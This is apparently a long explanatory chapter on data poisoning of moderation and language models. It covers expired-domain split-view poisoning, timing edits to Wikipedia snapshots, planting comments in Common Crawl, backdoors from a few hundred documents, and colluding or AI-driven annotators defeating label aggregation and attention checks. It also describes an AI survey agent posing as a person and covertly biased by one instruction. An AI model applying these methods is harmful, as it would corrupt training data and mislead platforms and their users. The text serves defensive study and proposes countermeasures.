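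Jigsaw's best-known product is Perspective, a free service that has scored the toxicity of comments since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026 and will not directly help users move to another tool, according to the company's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It stopped accepting requests for access in February.

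Perspective's scores will outlast the service because researchers and developers used them to make other data. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 29 in which developers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data. They also published its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that people can keep studying it. A team that used those scores as labels for a new classifier would train it on Perspective's mistakes too.

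Some of those mistakes came from the mix of public comments rather than from an attack. Early versions rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw's team had checked the raters' labels for accuracy, but Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* describes a second audit, which found that most training comments mentioning race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. OpenAI had the same problem with the phrase "all immigrants", on a smaller scale. Filtering web text with such a classifier could make the imbalance worse. If the filter removes harmless sentences about gay people, the next language model is trained on fewer of them, and an attacker needs fewer bad examples to outnumber those that remain.

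Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anybody had poisoned Perspective on purpose. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were, where the data came from or how the labelling worked. Jigsaw also retrained the model without publishing version numbers or lists of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on a standard collection of prompts, in which a later version of Perspective moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, reducing the number rated toxic by 49%. The change may well have been an improvement, but researchers could not have distinguished it from an attack using only the scores.

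Testing a classifier on another public collection may not help either. Hartmann and colleagues note that public toxicity test sets usually use the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data. A classifier that has learned the scheme's errors will score well by repeating them.

Publishing a labelled dataset also helps attackers plan. Anyone can download it and count the harmless comments that contain a certain phrase, which is most of what they need to estimate how many poisoned examples would outnumber those comments. Attackers may be unable to add examples to the finished dataset, but they could add them to the training data when a team combines the dataset with newly collected posts.

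### Operation Google

In September 2016, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, tried to poison a moderation model by changing how people wrote in public. Jigsaw had just shown journalists an early abuse-detection system called Conversation AI, and Kantrowitz traced the campaign to a discussion of that project in *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*. Participants in the campaign, called "Operation Google", replaced slurs with the names of companies and products, using "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews.

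Couts explained in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google* that the campaigners wanted the system to associate the code words with the slurs they replaced, so that Google would censor its own name. Like the 2008 attacks on spam filters, the plan relied on correct labels. Annotators would rightly mark the posts as hateful, and the campaigners hoped the model would learn to treat the word "Google" as a sign of hate.

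Some of them doubted that this would work. The New Statesman quoted users who worried that ordinary people would never join in, and reported that others expected the model to use context to tell the two meanings apart.

*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of 4chan's /pol/ board, measured how far the campaign spread. On 22 September, the day the campaign began, the word "google" appeared on the board at more than five times its usual rate, and "Skype" at almost twice. The burst was over by 26 September. The researchers also searched a 1% sample of all public tweets for five of the campaign's hashtags. On the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of 3 million sampled tweets, which suggests about 500 on all of Twitter. They did not count tweets that used the code words without a hashtag, so the total number of coded tweets was higher.

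None of these accounts documents an effect on any model. Couts wrote that the plan would fail because the system could recognise racist uses of "Google", but cited no test. The New Statesman called the effect unclear. Kantrowitz asked Google and Twitter for comment and reported no answer. The system that journalists saw in 2016 was also not the one Jigsaw released the following year. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Jigsaw's chief research scientist, Lucas Dixon, explained that the earlier system was a research model trained specifically to detect personal attacks. Since Jigsaw did not document where Perspective's data came from, nobody outside the company can check whether it included posts from the campaign.

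The campaigners had also chosen a difficult word to poison, because they would have had to outnumber a great many harmless comments containing "Google". A rare word would have been far easier to poison, but would have embarrassed Google less. The code words were probably more useful for evasion, because a filter that looks for known slurs would miss them from the start.

### Web addresses that change hands

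The campaigners could not know whether Jigsaw would ever collect their posts. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways for attackers to be certain that their content will be collected. Both exploit the way people distribute very large datasets.

Many image models learn from collections of captioned pictures. Storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive, and publishing them can infringe copyright or privacy, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions instead. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites.

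The attack, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning, starts when a listed website's domain name expires. An attacker can then buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. People who download the dataset after that get the attacker's picture with the original caption, although the maintainer's list has not changed.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets, LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). COYO-700M was already vulnerable when it was released, because its compilers had spent nearly a year collecting web addresses and some of the domains had expired by then.

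To find out whether anyone still downloaded the ten datasets they studied, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. They sent back an error message instead of a picture. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

The attacker can't edit the captions but can sometimes create mislabelled examples by replacing the pictures. If a dataset lists a picture as harmless and someone replaces it with a violent one, the violent picture is now labelled harmless. This would apply to any labelled moderation set that its maintainers distribute as a list of web addresses.

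Carlini and colleagues also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify one particular picture as unsafe. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on it. Buying the domains that hosted those pictures would have cost at most $1,000. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Attacks meant to make the model mistake a picture for some other object succeeded 60% of the time. The poisoned model was trained to match pictures with captions, not to moderate content, but the filter inherited its error.

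The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. They had the original pictures for CC3M, a smaller dataset, and found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different images. Those images were advertisements from a company that trades in domain names. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, though they could check only a sample of the domains whose pictures had changed.

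### Wikipedia edits before a snapshot

The other attack targets Wikipedia. An attacker can change almost any article, but volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes. People who train language models, however, download a snapshot of the site, which Wikimedia makes twice a month. If a malicious edit is on the page when the software copies it, the edit stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer reverts it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

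The attacker has to know when the snapshot software will reach a given article. The software goes through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia publishes the starting time, so the timing of the previous snapshot is a good guide to the next. The researchers could usually predict the moment to within about 30 minutes. Allowing for further uncertainty, they estimated that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of that moment, on average. About 32% of the reverted edits they studied had stayed up for more than an hour.

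Carlini and colleagues used the timing errors and how quickly edits are reversed to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. The same calculation for 35 other languages gave figures from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias tend to be more vulnerable because the software copies them more quickly and predictably.

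The researchers made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that anyone trying to edit 6.5% of Wikipedia would run into rate limits and bans. The estimate is more informative about a single article, where an attacker has a modest chance of success at each snapshot and can try again at the next.

How much these Wikipedia edits matter for moderation depends on how much of the underlying model's training data comes from Wikipedia. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, on which many abuse classifiers are built, and BERT's multilingual version was trained only on Wikipedia. Future edits cannot affect existing copies of BERT, but they could affect a similar model trained on a new snapshot. In Dolma 3, a recent public dataset for training language models, Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents. Carlini and colleagues estimated how many edits would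 get into the data but did not estimate their effect on a model, and false statements in an encyclopedia do not necessarily affect how a classifier judges insults.

### Comments under other people's pages

Most of the text in modern training data comes from ordinary web pages that an attacker doesn't own and can't edit, but many of these pages let readers comment. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment left on such a page would end up in a language model's training data.

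Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in their own copies with invented ones. They then ran the software that developers use to extract readable text from a page, and 71.9% of the invented comments remained in the output.

The last step was filtering, for which they used the rules behind Dolma 3. Simple checks on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages with comments. Of these, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a classifier that rates the quality of writing. Multiplying the three gives 5.5%. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page gets into the training data is therefore

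0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the individual steps multiply to 0.13%.)

At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, would have to try

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages

Because 96.6% of those pages would have nowhere to comment, an attacker who first used software to find pages with comment sections would have to post only about 6,300 comments (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)).

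This estimate leaves out several obstacles. Graf and colleagues counted a page as open to attack if it had a comment system, whether or not strangers could use it. In a separate count, they found that only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to search about 820,000 pages, rather than 190,000, for the same number of successful comments. Spam filters and site owners would also delete some comments before the archive copied the page. Other developers filter their data differently.

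The figure of 250 may not carry over to comments either. Souly and colleagues used whole documents, whereas the invented comments averaged 37.5 words and shared a page with other text. Some developers also now use a language model to rewrite web text in better English before training on it, which tends to remove gibberish like that in Souly and colleagues' documents. When Graf and colleagues tried this, 1.2% of the poisoned passages containing random characters survived, compared with 65.3% of those that merely claimed one product was better than another.

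They therefore used such claims to test the effect on models. They wrote short questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and mixed them into the training text of models of five sizes. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe conversation and measured again. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored than clean models of the same size, before and after fine-tuning.

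| Parameters | Poison is 0.001% of the text | Poison is 0.1% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 → 1.8 | 18.6 → 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 → 3.1 | 20.1 → 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 → 4.2 | 19.6 → 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 → 1.5 | 20.7 → 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 → 2.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 |

The largest model's shift fell from 19 points to 2.6 after fine-tuning, although the fine-tuning data did not target the poison. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift.

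Before fine-tuning, the lower dose had nearly four times as much effect on the largest model as on the smallest. The largest model was trained on 20 times as much text, so the same share of poisoned text amounted to 20 times as much of it. This fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share.

The lower dose is also more realistic. If the average page has 750 words, a comment makes up 5% of it. Only 0.13% of pages allow comments, so an attacker who left a comment on every one of them would supply about 0.0065% of the text. The 0.1% dose is about 15 times as large.

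It's unclear how any of this would affect a moderation model, because preferring a brand is very different from judging whether a post is abusive. A classifier's fine-tuning data might contradict the poison more directly than general conversation does. If so, less of the effect should remain. But if the poison concerned a small community that the labelled examples never mention, fine-tuning would not correct it.

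Advertisements did not give attackers a way to add text to Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues had expected this route might work too, because advertisers can pay to place text on thousands of sites. They examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, because it saves each page before the advertisements load. When they loaded 10,000 pages fully, most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames whose content the crawler couldn't read as part of the page. None of the text it did pick up came from an advertiser.

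### Protecting the data at its source

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If a dataset's maintainer publishes the hash of each picture, people who download the picture later can compute its hash and discard the file if the two differ, which stops split-view poisoning. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the datasets they had studied, and the maintainers of six, including LAION-400M, then added hashes. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check the hashes.

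By the time of the paper's 2024 version, COYO-700M had still not added such hashes, and three large datasets released after the original warning also lacked them. Hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older face datasets had included hashes since before the warning, but nearly all the programs people used to download those datasets ignored them.

Strict checking also throws away a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million pictures originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners had resized, compressed or otherwise changed the rest. More tolerant hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them.

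A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded the hash. If the page already contained a malicious comment at that point, the copy with the comment will pass the check.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when to edit an article. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles against a single malicious edit. They also suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. In their data, volunteers had reverted about half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day, so the delay would remove four-fifths of the vandalism that would otherwise remain in the snapshot. Researchers at Wikimedia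 acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report a change to the snapshots.

A delay works only if somebody notices the edit. Attackers could choose neglected articles or languages with few volunteers, or use Sybil accounts to restore an edit each time someone removes it. They could also write something that looks reasonable to a human editor. This worries moderation teams most in smaller languages, which have less clean text to outweigh the poisoned text. Graf and colleagues expect the same problem with comments in these languages, since an attacker can more easily saturate a small amount of text.

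Graf and colleagues suggest that developers treat comments separately from the main text of a page, either by removing them or by filtering them more strictly. Removing them would close this route, but it would especially hurt moderation models, because a model that has to judge comments benefits from training on some. A stricter filter would keep part of that benefit, but the protection would depend heavily on the filter's quality, and existing filters can have blind spots. For example, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, so if a developer submitted whole pages, the scores would not have reflected the comments at the bottom.

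They also suggest comparing copies of the same page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. A sudden wave of similar comments on thousands of old pages would stand out. But most new comments are honest, and a patient attacker could post a few at a time. Graf and colleagues propose these measures without having tested them.

All these checks are easier if developers record where each piece of text came from and when they collected it. A web page's address alone is not enough, since the domain may have changed hands. For labelled comments, developers also need to keep the exact version of the dataset they used. If a source later turns out to have been poisoned, they can then find the affected examples and work out which of their models learned from them.

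Government agencies now recommend much the same. The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *AI Data Security* (2025) gives guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. The NSA issued it in May 2025 with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The agencies describe both split-view poisoning and frontrunning and repeat the $60 figure, according to CADE's *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*. They advise anyone who uses such data to verify its hashes and look for content credentials, which are records attached to a file that show its origin and edit history, according to OR Manager (2025), a trade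 publication for hospital managers.

The advice suits files with a known publisher better than comments. A content credential can show that a picture came from a certain news agency and that nobody has altered it since, but an anonymous reader's comment rarely has anything similar.

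## Labels from crowd workers, volunteers and AI annotators

A comment can come from a well-documented source and still enter the training data with the wrong label. Services buy labels from contracted annotators and from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for small payments. Some rely on volunteers, and many now use language models. Any of these annotators can make mistakes, and some may mislabel items on purpose. The usual precaution is to have several annotators label the same item and combine their answers.

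### How several labels become one

The simplest method is majority vote, in which the label that most annotators chose becomes the training label. Suppose three annotators mark each comment as violating or permitted, and each of them independently errs on 10% of comments. The majority is wrong when at least two of the three err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%

If 20% of annotators always give the wrong answer and the rest are wrong 10% of the time, a label from a randomly chosen annotator is wrong with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. A majority vote among three randomly chosen annotators is then wrong 19.1% of the time. Buying more labels per item reduces this error rate, but slowly.

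| Labels per comment | Majority wrong, honest pool | Majority wrong, 20% always lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 13.8% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 7.6% |

Nine labels per comment from the corrupted pool are less accurate than three from the honest one, and cost three times as much.

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979, weights annotators by reliability. Neither their reliability nor the correct labels are known at the start, so the model estimates both by alternating between two steps. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) sets out these steps for tasks with two possible labels. Each annotator k has two accuracy rates: αₖ is the chance of recognising a violation, and βₖ is the chance of recognising a permitted item. The share of all items that are violations is p.

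The first step uses the current estimates of these rates to calculate the probability qᵢ that item i is a violation:

qᵢ = p · Aᵢ / (p · Aᵢ + (1 − p) · Bᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the probability that a violating item would get the same labels as item i. It is the product of one factor per annotator, which is αₖ if annotator k chose "violation" and 1 − αₖ if they chose "permitted". Bᵢ is the probability that a permitted item would get the same labels, so its factors are 1 − βₖ for "violation" and βₖ for "permitted".

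The second step uses these probabilities to estimate the annotators' accuracy again. If xᵢₖ is 1 when annotator k chose "violation" for item i and 0 otherwise, then

αₖ = Σ qᵢ · xᵢₖ / Σ qᵢ

βₖ = Σ (1 − qᵢ) · (1 − xᵢₖ) / Σ (1 − qᵢ)

The sums cover the items that annotator k labelled, and p becomes the average of all the qᵢ. The steps repeat until the estimates converge, and item i counts as a violation if qᵢ is above 0.5.

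For example, two annotators who are right 60% of the time might label a comment a violation, while one who is right 95% of the time labels it permitted. If half of all items are violations, the probability qᵢ that this comment is a violation is 0.11. The comment is therefore labeled permitted, whereas a majority vote would have labeled it a violation.

An annotator who always lies does little harm to this method, because once the model has estimated that the annotator is nearly always wrong, it treats their "violation" label as evidence that the comment is permitted.

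The method fails when colluding annotators outnumber honest ones. If you swapped every true label and adjusted every annotator's error rates to match, the model would fit the data equally well. The labels alone can't show which version is true, so the model depends on most annotators being right most of the time. If a team fits the model only to comments about one topic, and colluders supply three of the five labels on each comment, the model will rate the colluders as nearly perfect and the honest annotators as nearly always wrong.

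### Lying about a single topic

Most saboteurs would have no reason to lie on every task. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, by Tahmasebian and colleagues, describes adversaries who answer some tasks reliably, so that the system rates them as good workers, and lie only on the tasks they care about.

Suppose 20% of annotators deliberately mislabel comments about one religious minority, which make up 1% of all comments, and are otherwise as accurate as everyone else. A majority vote of three annotators is then wrong on 19.1% of comments about the minority, but the error rate over all comments rises only from 2.8% to about 3.0%.

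Dawid–Skene can make this worse. Someone who lies only about attacks on the minority is right 99% of the time overall, so the model may rate this person above honest annotators who are right 90% of the time. Suppose the liar marks such an attack as permitted and two honest annotators call it a violation. If half of all items are violations, the model gives only a 45% probability that the comment is one, so it accepts the false label, where a majority vote would have been correct. The model then counts the false label as a correct answer and raises the liar's rating.

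Many platforms test annotators with check questions, which are items with known answers mixed into the ordinary work. If the platform picks them at random from all comments, the chance that 50 check questions include none about the minority is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

An annotator who lies about only one topic therefore has a 60% chance of never being tested on it. Those who are tested on it will usually get only one of the 50 test questions wrong, while an honest annotator with a 10% error rate gets five wrong on average.

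A platform that wants to protect this topic needs check questions about it. If it asked ten, the liar would get them all wrong, and only about one honest annotator in 600 would get five or more wrong. But ten questions on each of 100 topics would be 1,000 questions per annotator, so the platform has to choose which topics to protect. It also has to keep replacing the questions, since a liar who recognises one can answer it honestly.

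### Experiments on crowdsourced labels

Miao and colleagues tested how far a small group of malicious workers posing as honest ones could change the results of Dawid–Skene. Their simulated attacker controls several accounts and chooses labels that flip as many final results as possible while keeping the accounts' estimated accuracy high. The accounts agree with the honest workers on items they are unlikely to flip and give false labels on items they might.

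The researchers added such accounts to real labels from crowd workers. In one dataset, 64 people had judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine. When 27% of the workers were malicious, the attack changed the result for nearly half of the photographs. Accounts that always disagreed with the honest workers, or answered at random, had very little effect. In another test on the same photographs, two malicious workers flipped more than 10% of the results with 250 labels each, together less than 3% of the total.

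On a set of 1,000 tweets that workers had labelled for sentiment, the attack never changed more than about 2% of results. This is probably partly because each tweet had 20 labels, while each photograph had about eight. However, a third dataset, in which workers judged whether two product descriptions matched, was less vulnerable than the photographs despite having only three labels per item. Smiles may be easier to attack because honest people disagree about them, so that a few extra votes decide the result. Ambiguous comments have the same weakness, and active learning selects them for labelling.

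The attacker in these tests could see every honest label before choosing its own, which a real attacker would rarely be able to do. When the attacker could see the honest labels for only 30% of items, the attack was weaker but still did better than always disagreeing or answering at random.

Workers on open platforms can often choose what they label, and volunteers usually can, which gives attackers a further advantage. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, designed an attack that picks items on which honest workers are divided. Suppose liars still make up 20% of the pool but concentrate on one topic and supply half of its labels. A majority vote of three workers would then be wrong on 57% of the items in that topic.

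Chen and colleagues also studied an attacker who doesn't know how the platform combines labels. This attacker plans the attack against a substitute method and then uses it on the real one. Dawid–Skene was among the best substitutes, because attacks designed against it transferred well to other methods. Keeping the method secret is therefore weak protection. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an attack in which the attacker uses the system's published results to improve the next attempt. A platform that immediately tells annotators whether they passed a check question might help an attacker in a similar way.

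Some annotators give scores rather than choosing between two labels. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked methods that average such scores and give more weight to workers whose scores are usually close to the average. In one dataset, 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. With 10% malicious workers, the mean squared error reached 93.69, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. This would matter mainly for comments already close to the removal threshold. It is still a large shift for so few attackers, because by the paper's formula each targeted text had ten honest ratings and one malicious one. The malicious ratings also stayed within the range of the honest ones, so a filter for extreme values would not have caught them.

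Fang and colleagues tested two defences and report that both substantially reduced the error. The first splits the workers on each item into groups, averages the scores within each group, and takes the median of those averages, so a few attackers can spoil only the groups they are in. The second estimates how strongly each worker influences the results and removes suspicious workers before averaging. The first defence needs many ratings per item. With only three labels of "violation" or "permitted", each group would contain one person, and the median would be the same as a majority vote.

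*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* proposes using how annotators' answers vary together to find large numbers of cooperating adversaries. Two honest annotators who each err independently on 10% of items will agree on 82% of items. Colluders who follow the same instructions will agree more often than their individual error rates would predict. But honest annotators who share a background may also agree unusually often.

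### Crowd workers who use AI

Amazon's Mechanical Turk was the best-known marketplace for crowd work for 20 years. Amazon closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, and AI companies now tend to use specialised vendors that employ vetted experts, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026). Vetting makes it harder for a stranger to join the pool, but if the pool is also smaller, each person in it has more influence over the labels.

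Open platforms have long had trouble verifying who their workers are. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research by Litman, who found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker IDs on Facebook. He concluded that much of what looks like automated survey fraud comes from people who want the payment. A saboteur could buy Sybil accounts in the same market. Ten of them in a pool with 40 honest annotators would make up 20% of the pool, as in the example above.

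Many of the real people on these platforms have also submitted a language model's answers as their own. The Ukrainian news report *Amazon Will Stop Accepting New Customers for Mechanical Turk* (Sizov, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis that estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for their tasks. These workers were presumably trying to save time rather than corrupt the data. But anyone who pays three of them to label the same item independently may get three labels from the same model.

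Software can also do the whole job. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program built to take online surveys while posing as a person. It has an invented age, education and home state, keeps track of its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading, and ran each one 300 times. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

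Westwood then added one sentence telling the program never to answer in a way that was negative towards China. The share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. In a similar test, an instruction to favour one political party changed the program's answers about candidates, but the program still reported its assigned party affiliation. This selective change is much like an annotator lying about one topic. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents could have reversed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. Because they were very close, the result applies more to ambiguous comments than to clear ones.

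Other tests do catch such programs. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 tests to 211 people they watched in person, to several kinds of AI agent, and to respondents on seven platforms. Five worked well: one that detected unusual typing and pasting, one that set tasks that are easy for AI but hard for people, two that hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and reCAPTCHA, a common check for automated visitors. Among the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the platforms, the figure ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Mechanical Turk. Some respondents who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

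The tests caught every agent that worked alone and whose designer didn't know what the tests were. They were less effective when a person helped the agent. One commercial agent, ChatGPT Atlas, passed all five tests in a third of its human-assisted runs, although a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed. An annotator who asks a chatbot about each comment and then clicks the answer would probably be even harder to catch, because typing was the most informative signal in the study and choosing between two buttons involves no typing.

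Zhang and colleagues also had an expert design an agent with full knowledge of the tests, and the tests never caught it. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1, so they conclude that nobody could make money with it. That loss would deter fraud more than poisoning, because a saboteur isn't trying to earn the dollar. Anyone willing to pay for a propaganda campaign could afford several hundred such sessions.

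Researchers disagree about how often any of this happens. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing one survey is much easier than going undetected on a platform that tracks devices, account histories and behaviour over time, and that Westwood never tested the latter. They also object that he withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, but Zhang and colleagues' results on Prolific partly support their argument, since the failure rate there was not significantly different from that of people tested in person. A platform that knows its workers well seems to have much less of a problem, at least for now.

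### Language models as annotators

A service can also use language models openly as annotators, as in the pipeline described earlier that measures how much content breaks the rules. Models are cheap and don't tire, so a service can have one label the same item several times and take a vote. Voting reduces errors only to the extent that the repeated labels contain different errors.

Suppose three models are each wrong on 10% of comments. If their errors are independent, the majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If they always err on the same comments, the majority vote is wrong on 10%, so the second and third models add nothing. If they all misjudge the same 5% of comments and make their other errors independently, the majority vote is wrong on 5.8%, and adding more such models cannot bring that below 5%.

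Westwood gave his program hundreds of different personas and had them answer questions from a psychological scale that measures a desire for chaos. There were two statements that no persona ever endorsed. He thought this shared tendency probably reflected the model's safety training, and a small change to the instructions corrected it. A moderation team could correct such a tendency only after noticing it, and unanimous labels don't look like a problem.

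Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write twice as many examples as their labelled dataset contained, and automatically gave each text the label implied by the instructions or examples in the prompt. Adding these texts made their moderation model worse, probably because too many of them did not match their labels. A smaller synthetic set that the team had curated improved the same model.

An attacker could plant a backdoor in a downloadable model that many teams use for labelling. Every copy would give the same wrong label to a post containing the trigger, so a vote among copies would not reveal the error. Human labels might, but only if humans chose them. If a team checks its model against the majority label from three people, and two of them copied their labels from that model, the team is largely comparing the model with itself.

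### Honest disagreement and sabotage

Removing annotators who often disagree with the rest is one possible defence against poisoned labels. The main objection is that it can exclude the people whom abuse affects most, because disagreement about abuse often reflects annotators' identity and experience. Markov and colleagues name annotators' social and cultural backgrounds as one reason labels for undesired content are subjective.

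In Operation Google, 4chan users replaced slurs with company names. Suppose 10% of annotators recognise such a code because people have used it against them, and the rest see a harmless remark about a company. By the same formula as before, the chance that at least two of three annotators recognise the code, making the majority label correct, is 2.8%.

If 10% of annotators agreed to label harmless posts about a company as violations, their labels could show exactly the same pattern as honest disagreement from a minority group. In both cases, a small group of annotators agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. A method that looks only at the labels can't tell the two groups apart, and an automatic rule would remove both. An attacker could even use the rule to remove honest annotators. If colluders outnumber the members of a minority on posts about that minority, the members look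 unreliable.

One reply to this objection is to keep the distribution of labels instead of reducing it to a single label. If three of ten annotators call a comment a violation, the team trains the model towards a score of 0.3. This keeps the minority's view in the data, along with any attacker's. If 20% of annotators lie, the average share of "violation" labels on a permitted comment rises from 10% to 28%. That is still well below one half, whereas a majority vote among three would label 19.1% of such comments as violations. But a service that removes everything scoring above 0.25 would do worse with this approach than with a majority vote. The approach also needs more than three labels per comment, since three allow only four possible scores.

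Platforms can also judge annotators separately on each topic. Someone who is unreliable on spam may be the best judge of insults against their own community, and a dishonest annotator with excellent overall scores may deliberately mislabel everything on one subject. At OpenAI, for example, audits by category let Markov and colleagues retrain annotators on the categories that caused problems. But the right answers for a topic can be hard to decide. If the people who write the check questions don't recognise a coded insult, annotators who do will be marked wrong. For topics that affect a particular group, some of the people who write the questions and answers should therefore belong to that group.

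The third response is to send disputed items to trained reviewers. With three honest annotators who each err 10% of the time, 27% of comments get conflicting labels. If reviewers always settle these correctly, the only errors left are on comments that all three annotators got wrong, and the final error rate falls from 2.8% to 0.1%. If 20% of the annotators in the pool always lie, the error rate falls from 19.1% to 2.2%, but reviewers have to read 60% of all comments. Review is especially useful against targeted attacks, because liars who concentrate on a topic that makes up 1% of comments barely change the reviewers' total workload.

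Review is less likely to catch the coded insult. All three annotators would miss it 73% of the time, and because they agreed, the comment would not go to a reviewer. To catch more coded insults, a platform has to send comments about a group to annotators who know that group well. That gives saboteurs a reason to claim that they belong to the group, so the platform would need a way to check their claims without demanding sensitive personal information.

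Reviewers can also ask annotators to explain their labels. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to discuss ambiguous cases and disagreements between annotators and auditors, and then clarified the instructions. A platform could also test whether an annotator responds to what a post means by showing them one post that uses a company's name as an insult and another that complains about the company's software. An honest dissenter should label the two differently, while someone who wants the model to flag the name would mark both as violations. A saboteur who spots the test can pass it, but only by labeling some posts correctly.

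## User reports as training labels

A platform chooses its annotators and the posts they label, but it has much less control over user reports because anyone with an account can report any post. Reports are still attractive as training data because they are free and plentiful, and the people who send them often understand a post's context better than an annotator would.

Not everyone who reports a post thinks it breaks a rule. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) lists other motives, including objecting to the post's politics, helping a group get it removed, and holding a grudge against its author. Most reports may still be accurate, at least on some services. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that reported content on Yahoo Answers, where human inspectors checked the reports, very likely did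 break the rules.

### From a report to the model

The simplest way to learn from reports is to treat every reported post as an example of a violation. This lets an attacker control the label, which people who post comments usually can't do. They can use one account to post a harmless comment containing a chosen phrase and another to report it. In the earlier example of a phrase that occurs in 200 comments, the attacker needed 300 harmless comments labelled "abusive". If reports serve as labels, that takes 300 posts and 300 reports.

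Appeals and "not spam" marks push the model toward permitting content. Spammers can send spam to accounts they own and mark it "not spam", which adds violating examples labelled as permitted to the training data.

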